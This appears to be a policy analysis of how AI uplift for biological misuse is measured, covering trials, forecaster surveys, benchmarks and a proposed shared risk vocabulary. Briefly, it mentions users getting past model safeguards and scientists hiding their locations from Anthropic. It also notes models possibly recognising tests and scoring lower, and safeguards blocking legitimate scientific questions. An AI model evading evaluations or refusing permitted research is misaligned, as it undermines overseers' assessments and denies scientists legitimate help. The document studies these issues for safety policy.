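Anthropic also tested planning by giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It compared participants who had only basic internet resources with those who also had Claude. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

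Anthropic later ran trials that scored written laboratory protocols. According to Anterola and colleagues, the measured benefit rose to just under the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. They report that Anthropic's testers then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Recent models can also sometimes recognise a test, which might lower their scores.

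The fourfold figure comes from problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had no AI. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

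Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory instead. They worked with Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site explains why they used a laboratory by pointing out that somebody who has memorised a driver's manual may still be a poor driver.

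| Study | Participants | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | People playing attackers | A viable written plan | No statistically significant difference |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Groups of 8 to 10 | A high score for a written plan | Uplift that Zhang and colleagues call "notable" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
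| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three finished laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

The studies also differed in whether the models they tested had safeguards. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trials, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants still reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. Uplift measured without safeguards shows how much a model could help someone who got past them, while uplift measured on the released version shows how much it could help an ordinary customer. A company might want to know either, but it should not compare the two.

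### One trial, several headlines

The laboratory trial is the best single source on novices, but people have described it very differently. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups, one with the internet and the other with both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five basic tasks, using low-risk materials. The scientists judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The team registered the main endpoint before the trial. It was finishing all three core tasks, which together model the work of producing a virus.

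Four of the 77 people with AI finished them, and so did five of the 76 without it. The same trial also supports several other headlines:

| What the reader looks at | With AI | Without AI | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | "No significant uplift" |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | "Uplift just short of significance" |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | "Significant uplift" |
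| 22 intermediate steps | Ahead on 21 | Ahead on 1 | "AI helps at almost every step" |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | 1.42 times the success rate | – | "Modest uplift likely" |

The first headline best represents the trial's result, because the researchers chose that endpoint before they saw any data. Someone who looks through enough other endpoints will usually find one that favours AI. If a treatment does nothing, five independent comparisons have about a 23% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

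So few people finished the core tasks that the main endpoint provides little information. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

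The estimate for a typical task combines results from all five tasks, so it depends less on one or two lucky participants. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the study, so it deserves less trust than one registered in advance. It is still the better guide to the size of the effect, and it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

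The word "significant" adds to the confusion. Companies use it in their thresholds to mean large, while in statistics a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it may be tiny. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models in the trial "provided no significant uplift". That is correct in the statistical sense, but a reader familiar with companies' safety policies could think the trial had ruled out a large uplift, which it had not done on the main endpoint.

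### What people believed beforehand

When data are weak, people can reason correctly from the same trial and still disagree, because their conclusions depend heavily on what they thought before. Suppose AI either makes no difference to a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks or doubles it. By a rough calculation, the trial's result on the main endpoint is about three times as likely if AI makes no difference. Someone who was 80% confident in the doubling before the trial should now be about 57% confident, and someone who was 20% confident should now be about 8% confident.

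Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute, before and after the forecasters learned the trial's result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Before learning it, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

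The superforecasters did best in absolute terms, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. The virologists did worst, greatly overestimating novices' success with medians of 30% and 40%. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, which is closer to the trial's estimate for a typical task than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. Which group predicted the trial best therefore depends partly on whether uplift means a difference or a ratio.

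Parry and colleagues also asked all the forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, so it was broader than misuse. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter 1% or more.

These respondents all had the same written definition, which included a year, a death toll and a sum of money, yet the upper quartile of their answers was 200 times the lower. This is strong evidence that the dispute is not only about words.

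Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. The trial had surprised most of them, but 30 left their outbreak forecast unchanged, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large surprise about the trial need not change the outbreak forecast much, because the trial covered only novices using one summer's models, and an outbreak could come from experts, states or a laboratory accident. The range of answers narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so some may have moved towards the group rather than in response to the evidence.

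The survey also gives a rough idea of how uplift relates to risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely the outbreak would be if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk. Saying that AI had "increased the threat five times" would confuse uplift with risk.

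### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

People who accept the trial's result can still disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which fits that explanation. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not change much.

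The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks. The researchers read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original data, 56 people with AI seemed to have made the right choices at a computer-only stage, and 12 of them finished the task, which suggests a 21% success rate at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made the right choices, so the rate could be as high as 41%.

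The higher figure may overstate the participants' practical skills, because people who notice a chatbot's mistakes are probably also better at laboratory work. But it does show that poor laboratory skills were not the only problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, similarly told the Hindustan Times that the models would often quickly produce plausible but wrong answers.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle badly written questions better. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a new trial should show more uplift. The forecasters did not expect a big change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the question is open, and agreeing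 on a definition of uplift would not answer it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the alarm about AI in biology comes from a written test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting difficult experiments. According to the Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they answered, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

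Virologists who score 22% can still be right about most individual statements, because each question offers several statements and they have to identify all the correct ones. Suppose every question had five statements. An expert who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time, because 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. A model that was right about 90% of statements would score 59%. The model would still be more accurate than the expert, but its lead would be 16 percentage points on individual statements, compared with 37 points on whole questions.

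Novices with AI scored 28% on SecureBio's test in Zhang and colleagues' study, but they would probably have done better by copying the answers of OpenAI's o3, one of the models they could use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 43.8% as the leading model's score when SecureBio introduced the test, and that model appears to have been o3. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in other sets of problems, where models on their own often did better than people using them. A model's ability is therefore different from the uplift it gives, and can be much greater until users become more skilled.

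Beam is among the highest scorers on the test, but the test leaves out three of the things people most want to know. Its developer notes in *Beam Model Technical Report* that the test does not measure whether a model is willing to help with something harmful, whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory, or how much a user would improve with the model's help.

Written tests also become less useful as models improve. The research group Epoch AI found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though not on the Virology Capabilities Test. Once every new model scores near the top, a test can't show which is more capable. A related test on human pathogens is starting to have a similar problem for a different reason. Every model in the Beam report beat the human experts on it, and the best five scored within one percentage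 point of each other.

METR (2026), a post by one of the laboratory trial's authors, explains that when models did worse than experts on these tests, a company could use a low score as evidence that its model was not dangerous. Models now do better than experts, so the tests no longer provide that evidence.

### The measure that nobody has

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' biological thresholds into one common minimum and could not. They concluded that the obstacle was the lack of a suitable measure rather than the wording, which they think already converges at the lower level. Such a measure would have to cover the whole risk chain, be accepted by different companies, and leave room for models to score higher.

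| Measure | Room for higher scores? | Accepted beyond one company? | Covers the whole chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No, one part of it |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | No, mainly planning |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Not a scored test of this kind | No | Closest to it |
| Simulated network attack (cyber) | Yes, in July 2026 | Mostly | Yes |

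The last row shows the kind of measure that biology lacks. A model either finishes the simulated network attack or does not, and Britain's AI Security Institute has run the test on successive models. Anterola and colleagues admit that nobody has independently replicated it yet, so even this measure is not quite what they ask for. It may also soon leave little room for higher scores, since the best model in their comparison already finished the attack in more than half of its attempts.

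The diagnosis is persuasive about the lack of a good measure, but it slightly overstates how closely the companies' wording agrees. Anterola and colleagues themselves call the agreement "only textual", and even with a perfect test, the companies would compare its results with different baselines.

Biology also lacks an agreed way to use expert judgement in place of a test. Anterola and colleagues say such an exercise would need to be accepted across companies, cover the full chain, estimate each stage separately, and have an explicit baseline. RAND's exercise had a baseline but judged whole plans rather than each stage separately. The best stage-by-stage exercise was about cyberattacks. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union.

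### Forecasts that nobody can check

Even with better tests, forecasts of biological attacks would be harder to check than forecasts of cyberattacks. Companies and police forces record breaches, and specialists keep databases of software flaws, so analysts can compare their predictions of how often an attack succeeds with what happened. Anterola and colleagues call the difference from biology "one of kind, not degree", because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to test a forecast against.

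Estimates of yearly cyber losses are very uncertain, and success in a simulated network is only a proxy for success against a real one. But new incidents occur every year, so there is a fair chance that a bad estimate will be noticed.

A wrong estimate of biological risk could go uncorrected for decades. Suppose two forecasters give the lower and upper quartile answers in Parry and colleagues' survey, 0.005% and 1%, for the annual chance of the outbreak it describes, and both expect that chance to stay constant. If ten years pass without such an outbreak, the first will say this was 99.95% likely and the second about 90% likely. Neither will have much reason to change their estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 200.

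In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects biological danger from AI to appear along a spectrum rather than at a clear threshold. An AI system can find and exploit a software flaw without leaving the computer, so experts had a fairly clear idea in advance of what a dangerous cyber model would do. Biological harm requires physical work, and models might gradually help more with some of it. SecureBio worries that governments will be unprepared both for when a dangerous model will arrive and for deciding what counts as dangerous.

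SecureBio combines several tests into one index and argues from its steady rise that governments should prepare now. A reader commenting on the post asked how anyone would show that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The laboratory trial is the closest available evidence, but it covers only one kind of attacker and one generation of models.

### Whether to wait for proof

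Sceptics point to how few attacks there have been. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make somebody want to use them. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people do not want to commit it.

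This is a serious argument, mostly about the number of attempts. If only a lack of skill held attackers back, a large rise in the number of skilled people should have produced more attacks, but it has not. An AI system that spreads skill more widely might therefore add less danger than its test scores suggest. The argument is weaker for people who want to do harm but lack the skill, because the record of trained biologists is little evidence about them. Ten thousand peaceful graduates a year are good evidence about how graduates generally behave, but they are too few to rule out an attack by one person in several million.

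The usual reply is that nobody should wait for an attack to settle the matter. METR's post makes the more practical argument that good safeguards take months to build and test, so a company that waits until a trial shows a large uplift will have none ready. It recommends that companies build safeguards earlier and decide in advance which trial result would make them turn the safeguards on.

The post does not recommend treating every model as dangerous. A company that runs a model on its own computers can release it, wait for the next trial and tighten the safeguards if necessary. The somewhat higher risk during those few months may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This approach does not work for models with downloadable weights. METR also acknowledges that safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, which becomes a bigger problem as models become more useful to scientists.

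The precautionary argument is right that safeguards can't wait for proof. It is less helpful for deciding how strong they should be, because it applies equally to mild and drastic ones. Choosing between them still requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### What a definition would settle

Some of these disputes would end if people stated what they meant. Zhang and colleagues found that AI gave novices a fourfold gain in accuracy on tasks done at a computer, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in novices' ability to finish a sequence of laboratory tasks. These findings do not conflict, because the studies measured different endpoints.

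A definition could also settle whether the laboratory trial showed a "meaningful" uplift, but it would have to specify both the size of the effect and how likely that effect must be. Suppose two companies call uplift meaningful if AI doubles a novice's success at a typical laboratory task. The trial estimated that AI multiplied success at such a task by 1.42, and its interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the true figure was above 2. If one company acts only when a doubling is more likely than not, it would add no safeguards to the models of mid-2025. If the other acts whenever the chance exceeds 10%, it would add them. The companies agree about the data and about what "meaningful" means, but they require different levels of proof.

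Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum is cautious on this question. It would apply when the 90th percentile of simulated uplift passes a set level, such as a doubling, meaning that at least a tenth of the outcomes are that high. They want it applied to the stages that are now hardest for attackers, not to a typical task, so the trial could not trigger it. But the example shows how a trial with "no significant uplift" could justify action under a rule set in advance.

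Other disputes need more data, and researchers could collect much of it. METR says the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and it would like to see a similar trial about twice a year. Regular trials could show whether the models of 2026 help novices more than those of 2025 did, and whether the remaining obstacle is bad advice from the models or novices' lack of manual skill. The results would always be somewhat out of date, since companies released four new frontier models while this trial was running. Trials with expert teams would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and nobody has a simple test of success for original research.

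Trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, and a long period without one would barely narrow the range of estimates. Trials and definitions also cannot settle how many vaccine researchers a company should inconvenience to stop one possible attacker. People who agreed on every definition and measurement could still disagree about that, because they would be weighing daily inconvenience to scientists against a disaster that may never happen.

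## What would a shared risk vocabulary require?

A shared risk vocabulary would be a public set of terms, each with a fixed meaning, that companies, governments and researchers could all use to describe misuse risks. It would help two people find out whether they disagree about a danger or are only using different words for it. People would still have to decide separately how much risk to accept.

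Even specialists change definitions when they restate them. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Jackson and colleagues summarise this as more than 50 deaths. Anterola and colleagues mention both harms early in their paper, but only deaths in their section on biology. The shortened versions leave out attacks that injure many people but kill few. Both papers are trying to make risk thresholds more exact, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

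### Vocabularies that work elsewhere

Computer security has three well-known shared vocabularies. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, names the methods attackers use. Nuclear safety has INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 to rate events from 1 to 7.

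CVE numbers work partly because they identify a security flaw without rating its severity. A vendor who thinks the flaw is trivial and a researcher who thinks it is disastrous can both use the same number. Many organisations assign the numbers under common rules, and they can reserve one before publishing any details.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains how the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) works. An assessor answers questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs special privileges, by choosing from fixed options, and an equation turns the answers into a score. Assessors usually publish the answers with the score, so a critic can dispute one answer instead of the whole result. People still disagree about what the score means. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a critique that calls the score a proxy for an organisation's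 risk and not a proper index of severity.

MITRE takes the entries in ATT&CK from real attacks and updates the catalogue every spring and autumn, according to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026). This gives risk modellers a ready-made list of attack steps. The cyber study that applied Murray and colleagues' six-step method used ATT&CK to divide attacks into stages that other researchers would recognise.

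Each level on INES is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event can receive a rating because it harmed people or the environment, because a plant lost control of radioactive material, or because safety systems failed even though nobody was hurt. Poor information can still lead to a wrong rating. Japanese officials rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 5 for more than three weeks before raising it to 7. The INES guidelines also exclude malicious acts, so applying the scale to misuse would require changing it.

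### What carries over without a record of attacks

All four vocabularies depend on a supply of real cases, which biological misuse mostly lacks.

| Vocabulary | What it fixes | What it needs | What biology could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A name for each flaw | Flaws that people have found | Numbers for scenarios instead of attacks |
| CVSS | Questions, permitted answers and an equation | Flaws that people can examine | The questions and answers, but not the equation |
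| ATT&CK | Names for attackers' methods | Attacks that people have observed | Names for broad stages only |
| INES | Levels of severity | Reports of accidents and near misses | Tenfold levels, and the attention to near misses |

Numbered scenarios would be the easiest of these to introduce. If two companies both reported testing scenario 12, readers would know that they had the same kind of attacker in mind.

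The CVSS equation is a poor model for scoring biological risk because too few attacks are on record to check its results. A score of 7.3 would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

ATT&CK is the hardest to copy. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One obstacle is that there are few attacks to learn from. Another is that a published biological method might stay dangerous for years, whereas defenders can often respond to a published cyber technique by updating their software. A public biological catalogue would therefore have to name only the broad stages of an attack.

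Even those names currently differ between lists, so a report of "uplift at stage three" could refer to different steps. The third stage of an attack is "magnification" in OpenAI's list, "enhancement" in Anterola and colleagues', "acquisition" in the Frontier Model Forum's and "target selection" in one that Amazon researchers published in July 2026.

The most useful idea in INES may be that an event can matter even if it harmed nobody. The cases of scientists who hid their locations from Anthropic would get the lowest rating on a scale of deaths, but they show that one kind of safeguard failed. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses in AI misuse are poorly documented. Participants in their workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets the aviation industry report problems without going straight to the regulator. A similar system for AI could supply some of the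 cases that biology lacks, though a report of a blocked account would reveal more about safeguards than about how an attack would have ended.

### Terms, people and comparisons

The most basic requirement is that terms be measurable, meaning that two assessors with the same evidence would usually apply them in the same way. Otherwise a company can run its tests first and decide afterwards whether the result was "significant". The vocabulary's maintainers could check a term before publishing it by giving several assessors the same hypothetical case and comparing their answers.

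Assessors also need a fixed set of reference actors, because results for different people are not comparable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the Amazon paper mentioned above, sets a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for a non-expert. In biology, the person must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but not have a degree or minor in the life sciences or equivalent experience. This is much clearer than "not a subject expert". However, in its lower threshold, Anthropic gives the example of an attacker with an undergraduate science degree, so a biology graduate would fit Anthropic's description but could not take part in Amazon's study.

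Neither choice is wrong, and a shared vocabulary does not have to be limited to one. It could define four or five reference actors by education, laboratory experience, money and time, with every developer asked to test against at least one of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes up a similar task for open-weight models.

Baselines need names and dates for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the gain over "other publicly available research or tools", which, read literally, includes downloadable AI models. But their comparison group had only the internet and a traditional search engine, so the comparison was less strict than the definition implies. With a standard list of baselines, they could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "baseline 1, search without AI".

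The term "uplift" may also need to be split into narrower terms. Gupta and colleagues distinguish "generative" uplift, in which a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, in which it helps improve an existing plan. They measured revisionist uplift by having people plan without the model on one day and revise with it on the next. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day, but the distinction is still useful. Their separation of expert-level instruction from material uplift is also useful, because experts sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, while the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

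Severity bands would stop people from using "catastrophic" both for 50 casualties and for hundreds of millions of deaths. Bands that rise tenfold, as on INES, would suit figures this uncertain. But a band from 10 to 100 deaths would straddle several legal thresholds, so assessors should publish the estimated range as well as the band. They should also list deaths, serious injuries and financial losses separately. Readers could then apply whichever definition they needed without first agreeing on one meaning of "catastrophic".

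### One claim, written twice

A scenario template brings these terms together and prevents assessors from leaving out an awkward detail. The table gives an invented version of the claim "AI could help extremists carry out a devastating biological attack" with every term specified. The last column shows what the public would see.

| Field | Loose version | Fixed version | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
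| Scenario | None | Bio-12, version 2.0 | Yes |
| Actor | "Extremists" | Reference actor 2: one biology graduate with no professional laboratory experience | Yes |
| Target | None | Civilians in one city | Yes |
| Threat | "Biological attack" | A known infectious disease | General class only |
| AI system | "AI" | A named public chatbot with its safeguards on and no other software | Yes |
| Baseline | None | Baseline 1: search engine and textbooks, no AI | Yes |
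| Limits | None | One year and $50,000 | Yes |
| Severity | "Devastating" | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths if the attack succeeds | Yes |
| Test | None | Share of participants who finish a harmless laboratory exercise that covers only part of the attack | Result, but not the exercise |
| Chance of success at each stage | "Could" | A range for each stage | No |

Now suppose that three companies have tested their models on this scenario, with 100 people in each group. Their press releases say "threefold uplift", "no meaningful uplift" and "elevated risk". The completed templates show what lies behind those phrases:

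| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | "Threefold uplift" | "No meaningful uplift" | "Elevated risk" |
| Actor, limits and exercise | As in Bio-12 | As in Bio-12 | As in Bio-12 |
| Baseline | 1: no AI | 2: best downloadable AI model | 1: no AI |
| Success at baseline | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Success with the company's model | 12% | 12% | 10% |

Companies A and C used the same terms throughout, so their uplift figures are comparable. Success rose by 8 percentage points at Company A and by 6 at Company C. With groups of this size, chance could easily explain the difference, so it is not good evidence that Company A's model is more dangerous.

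Company B's uplift figure cannot be compared with the other two because its baseline already includes AI. Its model and Company A's produced the same success rate, 12%, even though the press releases seem to contradict each other. If Company B also published a result for baseline 1, all three figures could be compared in one table.

The template shows only which part of the question each company has answered, and does not turn any of these results into the probability of an attack.

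### Words that change between professions

People who work on AI, disease, weapons and law use many of the same words to mean different things. A shared vocabulary that ignored these differences would fail as soon as people from these fields tried to use it together.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | Dead and injured people, in emergency planning | Deaths, in much everyday speech | "Deaths" and "serious injuries" |
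| Exposure | Contact with a source of disease | How much harm a way of releasing an AI model allows | "Contact" and "access" |
| Vector | An organism that carries disease | The type of attack, in risk modelling | "Carrier" and "type of attack" |
| Control | Stopping an outbreak from spreading | The comparison group in a trial | "Containment" and "comparison group" |
| Model | An AI system | A calculation of risk | "AI model" and "risk model" |

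Jackson and colleagues adopted the last of these distinctions in their paper because they needed both meanings. Epidemiologists are not going to stop saying "exposure", and they have no reason to. A list of equivalents would let each profession keep its own terms and still tell other people what those terms mean.

Labels for attackers also need translating. Anterola and colleagues took a RAND scale that describes people trying to steal AI models and adapted it to describe cyber attackers who use AI against someone else. They warn that their tiers are not equivalent to RAND's, but a reader who knew only the labels could easily confuse the two.

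Translation also has to account for differences in scope. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies considered specialised design tools and found that these tools could not yet produce pandemic-level pathogens on their own. RAND examined developments that make misuse by capable people more plausible. Both could be right, since a tool that cannot do the work alone may still help an expert. But a government that read only the National Academies report might keep monitoring the risk, while one that read only RAND's might want to intervene.

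Some organisations have good reasons to keep a term broad. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that NTI wanted a definition of biosecurity that could include new technology, and that it has used this definition to bring AI into its work over the past two years. That flexibility helps a charity decide what to work on, but it is less helpful in a safety assessment, because this year's figure is hard to compare with last year's if the term has expanded to include new risks.

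### Version numbers

Definitions have to change as technology does, and without version numbers people will compare results that rest on different rules. *Graph of Effort* (2025) gives an example from software, the flaw CVE-2025-1156, which scores 7.3 ("high") under version 3 of CVSS but 6.9 ("medium") under version 4. The earlier revision from version 2 to version 3 changed the weights and added a severity level, according to *VulStamp* (2025).

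AI policies change faster. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison of company thresholds on 20 July 2026, but quoted the April wording of Anthropic's upper biological threshold, which Anthropic had replaced in May. They gave the policy's version number and date, so a careful reader can tell that the quotation is out of date. Someone who saw it without those details would think Anthropic still used that threshold.

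Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that risk models should be updated in response to evidence, not only on a schedule. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption would each justify an update. The same rule would suit a shared vocabulary, perhaps with a fixed yearly review so that its maintainers don't forget to check it. They should also reassess a few old scenarios under each new version, as the software example does, so that users can see how much of a change comes from the rules. SecureBio already publishes corrections to its assessments and promises a dated log of changes to its own practices.

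### Who would keep it

A shared risk vocabulary would need an organisation to maintain it, because without one it would soon split into private versions. Choosing that organisation is difficult because those that know most about AI models have an interest in the results. The Frontier Model Forum has written more shared definitions than anyone else in this field, but its members are the companies whose models it would help to classify.

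Jackson and colleagues report several suggestions from their workshop, including a body like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines results from many independent models. The IPCC works by consensus, which participants saw as a weakness because it lets governments press for cautious estimates. They thought its reports had tended to understate the pace of warming. AI companies and their governments could exert similar pressure on a similar body for AI. Participants also thought that an organisation should not audit a developer after selling it services.

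The Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards against biological misuse in the United States, with technical standards from NIST or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other countries could adopt shared standards later. This would sensibly separate writing the definitions from enforcing them, but the definitions would initially come from the United States, and other countries might not accept them.

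In Europe, a consortium led by FAR.AI is studying these risks in connection with the EU's AI Act, and the non-profit SaferAI leads its work on risk modelling. Anterola and colleagues hope the consortium will produce a standard way for experts to estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack. Companies would then have a reason to use that method, because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase.

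A custodian also needs secure funding. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme came within a day of expiring before the US government extended it. A small biological register with one sponsor would be at greater risk than CVE, which almost every large software company uses.

### What stays confidential

The template above withholds some fields from the public because a complete scenario could help an attacker. The rule for what to withhold should exist before anyone has results. Otherwise a company could publish reassuring findings and withhold the worrying ones as too dangerous to share.

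The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three groups. The public would get the main findings, the method of analysis and the limitations. Trusted networks would also get "fully specified threat models" and detailed results. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. The division is reasonable, but if "fully specified threat models" included the actor and the baseline, the public could not compare any two findings. Both belong in the public group because neither describes how to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues' participants similarly said that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive.

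The Forum also lets the tier for many items depend on the results. This may sometimes be necessary, since a test could reveal an unexpected danger. To prevent abuse, the custodian could adopt CVE's practice of reserving numbers. A company would have to register each test in advance, and the register would show that a result existed even if the result was secret.

### The attempts so far

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety tests. It distinguishes three methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-team exercises, in which people try to get harmful help from a model; and controlled studies, which compare people with and without access to the model. It also sorts tests by what they cover: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of laboratory or research work.

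Of the 18 published evaluations in the taxonomy's appendix, 12 used benchmarks and only 6 included a controlled study, the one method of the three that directly measures how much a model helps people. The taxonomy gives no reference actors, baselines or levels, so two controlled studies in the same category may still be impossible to compare. The Forum planned to match threat scenarios to its categories as a next step.

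The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does the same for safeguards, grouping them into five functions: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping the rest of society defend itself. It also marks which safeguards appear in every member's policy, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. This helpfully records agreement about names, but the taxonomy does not rank safeguards by how well they work, so a company could cover all five categories with weak measures.

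Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether humans or AI cause it, and whether it follows directly from the AI's use. The scheme clearly separates misuse from environmental damage or a gradual loss of human control, but it is too coarse for comparing misuse risks. Chin's entries for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks differ in only one dimension, and a lone novice and a state programme would get the same description.

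One of Chin's classifications also shows why terms need to be tested on several people. Chin calls a risk's reach "internalized" if its consequences fall mainly on people directly involved in the activity, and puts weapons of mass destruction in that category. But the victims of a biological attack are mostly bystanders, so another assessor could apply the same definition and choose the opposite category. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective.

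Anterola and colleagues go furthest towards a common rule by proposing a minimum that every company would accept and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still be stricter. For cyber misuse, the lowest level applies once a model can finish, within a fixed computing budget, the simulated network attack described earlier. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have reached it in April 2026, although only one of their developers had a cyber threshold.

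As worded, the rule can be triggered by a single lucky run, which it was meant to prevent. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, this is true whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The result also depends on the number of runs. A model that really succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in about 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. They say that testers must fix the number of runs in advance, but the minimum would need to specify that number for all companies. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would also help, because a model would then need two successes in ten runs.

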